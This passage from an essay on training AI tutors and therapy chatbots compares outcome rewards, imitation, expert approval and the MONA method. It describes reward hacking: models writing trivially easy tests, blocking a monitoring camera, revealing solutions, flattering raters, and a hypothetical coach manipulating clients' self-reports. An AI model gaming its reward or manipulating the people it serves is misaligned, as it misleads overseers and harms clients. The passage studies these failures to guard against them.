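where *y* is the predicted probability of a correct answer, *r* is the teaching score on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers mainly used λ = 0.5. They paired replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the better reply in each pair.

The predicted probability of a correct answer averaged 0.65 for the trained tutor's replies, 0.49 for GPT-4o's and 0.45 for the human tutors'. The trained tutor scored 9.37 out of 10 for teaching, close to GPT-4o's 9.40. The researchers also trained a version of the small model only to imitate the human tutors. That version averaged 0.47 for the predicted probability of a correct answer and scored 4.73 for teaching.

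The result is weaker evidence for outcome training than it may seem. The human tutors were crowd workers playing a role, so the comparison is a poor test of imitating skilled teachers. GPT-3.5 simulated their students. The same student model supplied the training signal and the final scores, so one would expect training to raise those scores. Two university students compared 50 sets of replies and preferred the trained tutor's, but their rankings of which reply would lead to a correct answer hardly agreed.

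One dialogue shows what the tutor learned to do. A student is confused about the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o works out the profit per half dozen and asks the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asks for the cost of half a dozen and adds, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of a correct answer rises from 0.59 to 0.84. Breaking a problem into manageable steps is often good teaching, but asking an easier question also makes a correct answer more likely even when the student has learned nothing new.

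The reward covers only the next answer, so this training is myopic even though it uses an outcome. Scarlatos and colleagues did not measure learning in real students, either immediately or later. They call the lack of real students their most significant limitation and list longer-term outcomes as future work.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues extended the reward to an AI tutor's whole conversation with a simulated student. After up to 16 turns, the student attempts the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is the main part of the tutor's reward. Other language models judge whether the tutor was helpful and avoided revealing the solution. If any judge rejects the conversation, a penalty, λ, is subtracted from the reward.

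Suppose one tutor gives away the answer and the client always succeeds, for an average reward of 1. Another tutor only offers hints and the client succeeds half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. Without a penalty for giving away the answer, training favors the first tutor. A penalty of 0.75 lowers the first tutor's average reward to 0.25, so training favors the second.

The experiment produced the same pattern on 500 new problems. The gain in the table is the percentage-point increase in the simulated client's success rate after the conversation.

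| Tutor | Gain | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor trained without a penalty sometimes revealed the solution even when instructed not to. With a penalty of 0.75, the tutor more than doubled the original gain and gave away far fewer solutions. The researchers also fine-tuned the original model only on conversations the judges had accepted. The fine-tuned model's gain was 8.9 points and it gave away the solution in 36.0% of conversations, so reinforcement learning did better here than imitating approved examples.

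But the simulated client attempts the problem with the whole conversation still in its input, and the client itself hasn't changed. The experiment also didn't measure any real student's learning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues write that a true measure would be a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned, which they leave for later research.

Shi and colleagues (2026) use future rollouts, or simulated continuations, to assign credit to replies within a conversation. Methods of this kind generally take several possible replies at the same point and simulate the rest of the conversation from each one. If students solve the problem in six of ten continuations after one hint and in three of ten after another, the first hint gets more credit. A reply can then earn a reward for an effect that appears several turns later. According to Adak and colleagues, the work also shows that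 high scores for individual turns don't guarantee an effective conversation. They group it with methods that rely heavily on simulators and student models, and don't include it in their discussion of studies that measured human learning.

Such measurements are rare in the field. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 directly measured learning in people, and one met their standard for transfer or delayed retention. Many of the 88 did not aim to show that anyone learned. Still, the case for training on delayed outcomes currently rests mostly on experiments whose outcomes were immediate and were not observed in people.

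### A patient who discounts the future

People often give up before they achieve long-term change, an obstacle that tutoring experiments leave out. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models a patient who wants to rehabilitate a shoulder but finds the exercises unpleasant. The patient weighs the discomfort of each session against the distant benefit, using a personal discount factor γ. If γ is low, the benefit counts for little and the patient skips the exercises.

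A simplified version of their formula shows how this works. Suppose recovery is five sessions away and worth 10 units to the patient, each session costs 1 unit of discomfort, and every session brings progress. The value of continuing is

V = 10γ⁵ − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)

Suppose also that quitting is worth zero. A patient with γ = 0.9 values continuing at about 1.8 and does the exercises. A patient with γ = 0.5 values it at about −1.6 and quits, even though both want the same recovery.

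The AI can help by temporarily raising γ, for example by guiding patients to imagine the future as if it were happening now. In the example, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 would be enough. The AI can also make the exercises less burdensome, perhaps by offering a badge or a motivational message. Reducing the burden of each session from 1 unit to 0.1 would bring the value for the impatient patient just above zero. The AI earns a reward when the patient recovers and loses some when the patient drops out or when it intervenes, which encourages it to help without intervening constantly.

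The best plan depends on the patient. In one of the paper's examples, a very short-sighted patient finds the exercises a heavy burden, and the AI does nothing until the patient is one step from recovery. Earlier help would presumably be wasted because the goal would still be too distant to motivate the patient. With an equally short-sighted patient who minds the exercises less, the AI intervenes from the start and stops before the end.

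Nofshin and colleagues built the model to learn quickly because a patient may lose interest in a health app after only tens or hundreds of interactions. They tested it on more complicated computer models of people, not on patients in treatment. They also assume that the effect of each intervention wears off by the next step. This keeps the calculations manageable but excludes much of what a good practitioner tries to achieve. A coach hopes that clients will become more patient and eventually need no help, but an AI planning with this model can't aim for that because the model doesn't include such changes.

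The model illustrates the strongest feature of outcome training. The AI's reward is based on a goal the patient has stated, and the AI can pursue that goal through weeks when the patient would rather stop.

### Outcomes beyond the system's reach

Critics object that a proxy can improve without benefiting the person. Measures of good practice have the same weakness. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), optimizing a measure of how well a tutor adapts to its students made the tutoring worse. Supporters of outcome training reply that developers should use results that the trained system can influence only by helping the person. A tutor can raise a student's confidence without teaching anything, but confidence alone will not enable the student to solve the equations in an exam that somebody else writes and grades.

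Chung and colleagues used an exam of this kind. In their trial at ten high schools in Taipei, all students had the same chatbot for a Python course, but only some received practice problems chosen by the adaptive algorithm. Five months after the course began, the students took a written exam in person without AI assistance, and external graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adaptive practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The algorithm chose problems to raise its own estimate of each student's mastery. Because the exam score was not the training reward, it provided an independent check on whether that estimate was a good target.

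Independent outcomes are harder to find in therapy and coaching, where an assessor often has to ask clients how they are doing. If an AI has persuaded a client that they have changed, the client may sincerely say so even if it isn't true. In the coaching example, the assessor would need to observe the client's behavior, such as how they handle a staged disagreement with a stranger. The details of the disagreement would also have to vary and stay out of the training data, or the AI coach could learn to prepare clients for that one scene.

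## Expert approval and selected demonstrations as middle positions

In training by expert approval, the reward is an expert's prediction of whether a model's response will help. An experienced coach can read a transcript today and predict whether the next suggestion will help, while an assessor judges months later whether the coaching worked, by watching clients handle a staged disagreement. Developers can also keep training by imitation but copy only the sessions that scored well on some measure. Both approaches go beyond copying everything practitioners do, and both limit how freely a model can search for ways to raise a score.

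### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. MONA addresses hacks that take several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not sufficient on their own.

An AI coach rewarded for clients' self-reported progress could learn a hack of this kind. In the second session, it tells the client that people who doubt their progress tend to lose it. In the twelfth, it asks how much progress the client has made. The early remark brings no reward by itself and the later question is harmless, but together they produce a high rating. An expert who read either session alone might see nothing wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early remark for the rating and makes such remarks more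 likely.

MONA cuts off that credit by shortening the optimization horizon to one step. To replace the lost foresight, an overseer estimates how much each action improves the prospects for what comes later. In a situation *s*, the model learns to choose the action *a* that maximizes

r(s, a) + f(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and f is the overseer's approval. In the formula for the return G, this amounts to keeping only r₁ and adding the approval to it. The coach can still learn to begin a demanding six-week plan, as long as the overseer sees the point of the first step.

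Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about how this changes the model's incentives, using a diagram in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. A model has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this week's action affects the client's state this week, which affects next week's state, and so on to the final rating. The model therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count when training adjusts this week's action, so the model has an incentive to control only the state that its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

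Training on expert approval still has a weakness, because the model has an incentive to control the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still learn to convince the person rating it that a bad action will turn out well.

### Why approval can't wait for results

The theorem holds only if the overseer decides whether to approve an action without seeing what it led to. Suppose the expert waits for the client's rating in the twelfth session and, if it is high, approves every earlier session. The remark in the second session would again get credit for the rating, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning.

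Approval can depend on results to different degrees. In the safest version Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers ask whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This restricts the model to plans the overseers could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the action will be if the model continues the task, because people can judge many plans they couldn't have devised.

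An overseer could also hand the prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market. But traders might foresee a high reward and bet on it without mentioning that it would come from a hack. Simulating the rest of the task brings approval even closer to observed results, and in one of the paper's experiments this caused hacking to return. In the extreme case, the overseer calculates approval from what actually happens, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

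A developer who follows this advice can't let experts look up a client's later scores before they grade the model's session. The experts can still draw on what they learned from their own earlier clients. But if they keep revising their forecasts after seeing how the model's clients fared, their grades will again depend partly on results, after a delay.

### Tests and cameras

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A separate copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that were far too easy.

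Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted toward the choice of tests. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. MONA earned a lower reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have picked the worse model.

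The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer". It could already solve problems this easy, and they wanted to leave room for improvement. But the incentive is realistic, since a tutor that sets its students' quizzes and is rewarded for their scores could learn the same trick.

Another experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The model is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a point, so the model can earn two by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

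The researchers based approval on how well a policy that already did the task as intended would do from each position. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the model pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the model needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizon gave strong performance without hacking. When they started MONA from a model that always blocked the camera, it stopped doing so during training. This suggests that MONA changes which behavior is rewarded, and doesn't merely keep the model from discovering the trick.

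Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact rates from the data that the original team had released for a neural network version, rather than from a new run. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%. MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behavior in 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the model never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The new runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. A model that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to hack, so Heath's pilot does not establish how well MONA works with imperfect, learned approval. This matters for coaching and therapy, where no expert can supply the perfect approval used in the original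 grid.

### One step better than the expert

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do at least as well as perfect imitation of an expert. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the model takes action *a* in state *s* and the expert handles everything afterward. If the approval includes an accurate forecast of the reward that comes after the model's action, MONA chooses the action with the highest Q.

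A perfect imitator takes the expert's own actions as often as the expert does. Its expected result, V(s), is the average of Q over those actions. The highest value in a set can't be lower than the average, so

max Q(s, a) ≥ V(s)

The same reasoning applies at every later step. Working backward from the end shows that MONA's expected result is at least as good as the expert's from every starting point. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as one step of improvement over the expert and imitation as zero steps.

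In the coaching example, accurate forecasts of progress would be 50 points for reassuring, 65 for rehearsing and 40 for persuading. MONA would always rehearse, so clients would make 65 points of progress instead of 61.75 under imitation. This gain is possible because practitioners reassure or persuade in 21% of sessions, even though a careful forecast would be highest for rehearsing. A practitioner might do this when tired, or because a client seems upset, and then judge the choice differently when reading the transcript.

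The theorem assumes that the forecasts are correct on average, which is a much stronger condition than honesty or experience. Suppose the expert is impressed by how cheerful clients sound after the coach persuades them that they have changed, and so forecasts 70 for that action. MONA would then choose it in every session, and clients would make 40 points, whereas imitation would use it in one session out of a hundred.

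Smaller errors matter too, because they can add up. If every forecast is within *e* points of the truth, the model may overrate its chosen action by *e* and underrate the best one by *e*, so it can lose up to 2*e* points at each step. If forecasts are accurate to within 2 points, a ten-session program could in the worst case end 40 points below what the expert would have achieved.

The guarantee also applies only to the reward the expert forecasts. If that reward is clients' self-reports, an accurate expert would score persuasion highest, and MONA would outperform imitation on self-reports while leaving clients worse off.

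### What MONA doesn't prevent

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since one flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately. In the programming task, the model could also write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Persuading a client that they have changed may take only one session, so shortening the horizon wouldn't help if the expert were fooled.

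The suggested remedy is to combine MONA with better ways of judging individual actions, and to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. In therapy, a step could be a reply or a whole session. Experts may find a single reply easier to check for flattery, but its purpose may only become clear later in the session. Judging every reply would also take far more of their time.

MONA also gives up good strategies that experts don't recognize. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top Go players, who later understood it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. An AI tutor could discover an odd exercise that works very well, but MONA would discourage it if experienced teachers expected it to fail.

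Even when experts judge every step well, MONA only removes the incentive for multi-step hacks. A model might still take the first step of a hack by accident, or have learned a bad habit before MONA training began, so Farquhar and colleagues don't promise that such hacks will never occur.

The 2025 MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. It argued that developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking, and should improve their monitoring first. It made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. A chatbot that treats vulnerable patients could be such a case, because covert manipulation may leave little for a monitor to find.

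### Who should do the predicting

In a 2020 exchange with Rohin Shah, who later became senior author on the MONA paper, AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether myopic training is worthwhile, objecting that it shifts the work of prediction from the model to the human. If a model sends an email, ordinary reinforcement learning can delay the reward until the reply shows whether the email was good. Myopic training requires an evaluation as soon as the model sends it. AlphaGo could learn from a simple rule for determining who had won, whereas approving its moves one by one would have required people to understand each move's advantages in advance.

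Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. If humans don't predict them, the model must, and humans have no good reason to trust that its choices will match what they consider good. He preferred to have humans make the predictions, possibly with help from the model.

He also argued that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward for results. A small error in such a reward can give a disastrous plan a high score, but a human who saw the model begin that plan would disapprove. Ngo answered that a human who notices the problem can penalize it under either method. He also doubted that forecasting protects people from manipulation. To judge the first paragraph of a novel, for example, a supervisor may have to imagine the rest of the book, including any propaganda the model would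 put in it, and that propaganda could influence them.

Shah and Ngo partly agreed. Shah accepted that myopic training doesn't ensure that a model plans only one step ahead, and Ngo accepted that when plans take years, people must rely partly on predictions to train a model in a reasonable time.

For teaching and therapy, the strength of Ngo's objection depends on how soon results arrive. The developer of an AI tutor can wait for Friday's quiz, and ignoring the scores would waste good information. For an exam next year or a relapse after treatment, even training on outcomes usually requires an early prediction of the result, such as the surrogate index. The developer must then choose between a statistical forecast, which a model may learn to exploit in ways nobody anticipates, and a practitioner's forecast, which is limited to what the practitioner understands.

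### Rewarding clinical skill

Clinical supervisors already judge therapists' technique without waiting for patients to recover. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) turned such judgments into a training reward using the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. Supervisors of cognitive behavioral therapy use this scale to score a session from 0 to 6 on each of 11 skills, such as setting an agenda with the patient and assigning homework.

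A small language model, Qwen3-4B, played the therapist and another model played the patient. After each had sent five messages, a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the conversation. The reward was

R = sum of nine skill scores − 0.1 × number of safety failures

with each skill score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers left out two skills on which human raters agreed too little. The safety failures were giving medication advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse or severe difficulty in functioning. Training compared four conversations for each patient profile, using essentially the same method as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' mathematics tutor.

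The reward is a form of expert approval, because it depends on good technique and not on whether symptoms later improve. But its horizon is longer than MONA's because the score covers the whole conversation, so an early reply can earn credit for a reaction it draws from the patient several messages later. MONA's theorem therefore doesn't apply within a session, although nothing that happens after the session affects the reward.

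The AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.56 with clinicians' scores, almost as high as the 0.58 between two clinicians. Two CBT practitioners on the research team also rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. A clinician from outside the project rated ten conversations from before training and ten from after it, and the average score rose from 0.19 to 0.69. The samples are small, but the improvement is large, and the evidence for it doesn't come only from the AI judge that supplied the reward.

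Huang and colleagues also tried to fool the judge by adding therapy jargon to 320 conversations. This more than tripled the average number of jargon phrases, but the score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. This crude trick failed, though a model in training might find a subtler one.

The results without the safety penalty are more worrying. Training still raised the judge's average skill score to 0.53, but the rate of safety failures also rose, to 0.43. The rate of failing to address a crisis was 0.7, against 0.1 with the penalty. A chatbot can therefore become much better at the techniques on a respected rating scale and still miss the most important thing in a conversation, such as a crisis.

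The team also compared several ways to improve the same model. The scores below come from the AI judge and cover all 11 skills.

| Method | Average skill score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.203 |
| Imitating human therapists' transcripts | 0.140 |
| Learning to prefer the best of four conversations to the worst | 0.308 |
| Improving only the model's instructions | 0.470 |
| Reinforcement learning on the skill reward | 0.611 |

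Imitation made the model worse by this measure. This result is evidence against copying an archive of therapy transcripts, but it is a weak test of imitating experts. Lines from counseling transcripts may be poor replies in a chat, as Therabot's developers found when their model answered "mm-hmm". The comparison also favors reinforcement learning, because that model was trained directly on the same judge's scores. Better instructions alone produced about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning.

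The trained model also did better with two patient simulators not used in training, but no real patients took part. After training, both the clinicians on the team and the AI judge still rated homework the weakest of the nine rewarded skills, though it is the one most clearly aimed at what patients do after the session. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their chatbot relieves symptoms, and higher skill scores would be evidence that it does only if those scores predicted how patients fare.

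### Copying the best sessions

Developers can also use a score only to choose which sessions a model should imitate. The score might be a client's report, an expert's forecast or a later exam result. The model then learns to predict what practitioners said in the selected sessions.

In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 coaching sessions that match the earlier example, coaches reassure in 200, rehearse in 790 and persuade (action C) in 10. For simplicity, all sessions with the same action have the same results. Ranking by self-reported progress puts the 10 persuading sessions first, then the rehearsals, then the reassurances. The table shows what happens when a model imitates only the top part of this ranking.

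| Sessions kept | Share with action C | Self-reported progress | Independently assessed progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 62.2 | 61.8 |
| Top 80% | 1.25% | 65.2 | 64.7 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| Top 2% | 50% | 72.5 | 52.5 |

Keeping the top 80% removes all 200 reassuring sessions, and real progress rises by about 3 points. After that, stricter selection can discard only rehearsals, so persuasion makes up a growing share of what remains. If the developer keeps less than about 7.7% of the sessions, clients do worse than if the model had copied all of them. Self-reported progress keeps rising as selection gets stricter, so a developer who sees only that measure has no reason to stop.

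The damage does have a limit. Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction *p* of N sessions, and the developer keeps the best fraction *q*. At most pN of the kept sessions can contain the behavior, and there are qN kept sessions in total. Its share among them is therefore at most

pN / qN = p / q

Selection can multiply the frequency of any behavior by at most 1/q, however misleading the score is. Persuasion reaches this limit in every row of the table because it ranks first. The same limit applies to average harm, so the top 10% of sessions can cause at most ten times as much harm on average as the whole archive.

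This is the reasoning behind quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of the actions that a trusted source, such as a human expert, might take, rather than taking the action with the highest score. Farquhar and colleagues object that the fraction and the source are hard to choose. In the coaching example, keeping 80% works well, but a developer would need the independently assessed results to know that.

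The limit protects clients when experts make the kind of mistake that makes MONA fail. If an expert forecasts 50 points for reassuring, 65 for rehearsing and 70 for persuading, MONA always persuades and clients gain 40 points. Imitating the 80% of sessions that the same expert rates highest gives 64.7. With accurate forecasts, MONA gives 65 and selection gives 64.8, a difference of only 0.2 points.

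Imitating selected demonstrations sacrifices more benefit when good practice is rare. If coaches reassure in 79% of sessions and rehearse in only 20%, imitating the top 80% with accurate forecasts raises the share of rehearsals to just 25%. Clients then average 53.75 points, compared with 65 under MONA. The developer could match MONA by keeping only the top 20%, but a misleading score could then make persuasion five times as common as it is among the coaches.

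The limit also grows if the developer repeats the process, training a model on the top 80% of sessions, then ranking and selecting from the new sessions it produces. If self-report remains the score, persuasion becomes 1.25 times as common each round and fills every session after 21 rounds. Many rounds of mild selection can therefore have the same result as optimizing self-report directly.

Selection can make harmful sequences more common by a larger factor than single harmful acts. If a manipulative plan needs three rare steps in three sessions, and the developer selects the top 10% separately at each step, the whole sequence could become up to 1,000 times as common. If the developer ranked complete courses of coaching instead, the sequence could become at most ten times as common, but the developer would need many complete courses to choose from.

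Selecting sessions from old records by a later outcome can introduce the same bias as outcome training on those records, because sessions with clients who were already recovering tend to rank highest. Ranking each session against others with similar clients reduces this bias if the records describe the clients well enough.

The 1/q limit applies to good practice as well as bad. If the developer keeps the top tenth of sessions, a technique that one coach in a hundred uses can appear in at most 10% of those kept. Selection can't introduce a technique that no coach uses.

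## Whether imitation limits competence

Copied sessions contain only techniques that coaches already use, which may limit how good an AI trained on them can become. The model might do worse than the practitioners it copies, or match them but never do better. Some researchers argue that it can even outperform every one of them. Each claim holds under particular conditions, so which one applies to teaching and therapy depends on the conditions those fields meet.

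### How errors compound

A model that imitates practitioners may fall short of them, the argument goes, because they led every session in its training records. When the model leads, its own earlier replies affect what the client says next. If it mistakes a bitter joke for a crisis and recites an emergency number, the client may become irritated and guarded. Good therapists' transcripts contain few such moments, so the model has few examples of how to respond and is more likely to make another mistake.

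Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a classic bound on the damage. Let ε be how often the model departs from the expert in situations that the expert reaches, let T be the number of turns, and let each turn cost at most 1. Then

cost of model ≤ cost of expert + εT²

With an error rate of 1% over 40 turns, the upper bound on extra loss is 0.01 × 40² = 16. If one error never led to another, the extra loss would be 0.01 × 40 = 0.4.

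The larger figure is possible in principle. An average error of 1% over 40 turns could come from a model that gets 40% of its opening remarks wrong and otherwise does what the expert would. If a bad opening spoils all 40 turns, the expected number of spoiled turns is 0.4 × 40 = 16, though with most clients a bad opening would spoil fewer than 40.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the model on the situations its own mistakes create:

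1. The expert performs the task, and the model learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The model performs the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new model on everything.
4. The developer repeats the second and third steps several times and keeps the best version.

The extra cost is then at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the successive models reach. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. When an expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 1 unit, u is 1 and the main term for 40 turns is again 0.4. When one mistake makes the client leave for good, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

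Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Using it in therapy would require clinicians to read the model's sessions and write a better reply at every turn. Therabot's team did a limited version of this when it wrote new dialogues to cover weaknesses that testers found. The method would also require people to talk to early, clumsy versions of the model, and those people should probably not be patients.

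### When the quadratic growth disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the classic analysis is too pessimistic about the loss that language models normally use, −log p(u | h). Added up over a session, this loss measures how probable the model made the practitioner's entire side of the conversation. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

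extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward a session can earn, n is the number of recorded sessions, and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. The number of turns, T, doesn't appear in the bound. If the reward is a single final result, such as an exam score scaled from 0 to 1, then R is 1 and longer sessions don't weaken the guarantee. If every turn can add a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows linearly with the number of turns.

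The proof depends on the first disagreement between the model and the expert. Until then, both have faced the same situations, so the probability that a session contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them leads it. If that probability is ρ, the model's loss exceeds the expert's by at most Rρ. In the example with the bad openings, ρ is 0.4 and R is 40, which gives 16 again. The old bound is therefore correct, but Foster and colleagues show that enough recordings make ρ small, and that the number needed doesn't grow with the length of the session.

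This result requires the model to use the same parameters at every turn, as language models do, and to be able to represent the expert's behavior. It also requires the expert to be consistent, which practitioners are not. When the expert's choices vary, halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If each turn is scored separately, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the session's length, unless each action matters little on its own.

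Asking the expert for corrections during training, as DAgger does, can't remove this growth in general, but it can help for another reason. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first step is so complicated that copying it would take a great many recordings, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. Similarly, a model may never reproduce the variety of a therapist's small talk, but it might learn from the therapist's corrections how to recover from an awkward start.

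In the experiments, a simulated walking figure and a model playing an Atari game fell no further behind the expert as the task got longer. In a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, the gap grew, apparently because longer sequences required a more complicated expert. The imitating network always had the same design as the expert's network, so it could in principle copy the expert, which isn't guaranteed when the expert is a person.

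### When the model can't copy the expert

Some of a therapist's choices depend on things the transcript leaves out. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied cases where no available model can represent the expert. Errors can then grow with the number of steps again, even with unlimited data. If the best available model is at a squared distance of ε² from the expert, ordinary training can settle on one at roughly ε² times the number of steps. With ε² = 0.001 and 40 steps, that is about 0.04. Any method that adds up a loss for each step has this problem in the worst case. A better method exists in theory but is impractical to run.

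How the error grows with sequence length depends on how distance is measured. Rohatgi and colleagues use Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that the model and the expert give to whole sequences. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which corresponds more directly to the training loss. Under KL, the error that arises because no available model matches the expert isn't multiplied as sequences get longer. This is reassuring about how well training can minimize its loss, but the available model closest to the expert in KL may still be a poor therapist.

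Christiano's Arbital essay on copycats contains an example of how badly this can go. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses. A robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot fails with probability *p*, it does the same thing as the person with probability

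0.05 × p

This is highest when *p* = 1. A robot that always fails matches the person 5% of the time. Stacking the blocks slowly is the best behavior, but a robot that always does so never matches the person, because the person never stacks slowly. The failing robot also scores better if the developer minimizes the KL divergence between the robot's behavior and the person's, or asks a judge to tell the robot from the person.

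Similarly, imagine a therapist who waits silently in 95% of the moments when a patient breaks off in tears, but gets uncomfortable and gives hasty advice in the other 5%. A chatbot that must answer every message can't copy the silence but can copy the advice, so the closest imitation gives hasty advice every time. Training on transcripts makes this mistake easy, because silence leaves no words to learn from. The chatbot might do better to write "take your time", even though this therapist never says it.

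A therapist's voice can cause the same problem. A blunt question may work because the therapist asks it warmly, but the same words may seem cold on a screen. To have the same effect, a model would need to write a softer sentence than any in the recordings.

Recording practitioners while they type in the same chat window removes much of this difficulty, but gaps in ability remain, such as judgment that the therapist has and the model lacks. Christiano doubted that these gaps have an easy, principled fix. He suggested falling back on training the model to maximize either outcomes or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behavior. The rater's score resembles expert approval, and a sensible rater would reward slow stacking. Christiano still hoped to repair direct imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

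*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) takes a related approach by modeling what makes an answer good instead of modeling the person who gave it. A therapist could ask about a fear in many equally good ways. A learner that predicts the exact wording has to learn the therapist's verbal habits, but it can avoid this by inferring what the good questions have in common. The paper shows that this approach needs weaker assumptions when the demonstrator is optimal. Few practitioners are, so the learner would also have to work out which of their replies were mistakes.

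### Matching and outperforming practitioners

In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that imitation is a good way to start, but that a learner has to act and learn from its own results to beat its teacher. Human examples rely on strengths that a model may not have, and they leave some of the model's own strengths unused. Wei's evidence is that reinforcement learning trains models to solve math word problems better than copying human-written solutions does. Similarly, an AI tutor can reread everything a student has ever typed, but human tutors' sessions contain few techniques that depend on doing so. The math result is a limited guide to work like therapy, where a remark can't be checked at once the way a math answer can.

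Christiano mentions that developers can raise the limit on an imitator's competence by having the model copy a person who is working with an AI assistant. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, for example, students learned more when their tutors had such help. A new model could imitate the assisted tutors, who could then use it as their next assistant.

A model can also exceed the ceiling without this kind of help. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first prove that the ceiling exists under certain conditions. If every expert is equally likely to answer each question and the model reproduces the mixture of their answers exactly, its average reward equals the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

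A developer can sometimes remove the ceiling by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely outputs. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, which works like a majority vote among the people it learned from. In the coaching example, coaches rehearse in 79% of sessions, so a model at zero temperature always rehearses. Its clients gain 65 points, as many as with MONA and accurate forecasts, while the coaches' clients gain 61.75. But if coaches reassure in 79% of sessions, the model always reassures, and its clients gain 50 points instead of the 52.9 they would gain from the coaches.

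Voting works when people are usually right and make different mistakes. If five experts are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such experts, it is right about 98% of the time. But if each expert is right just 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

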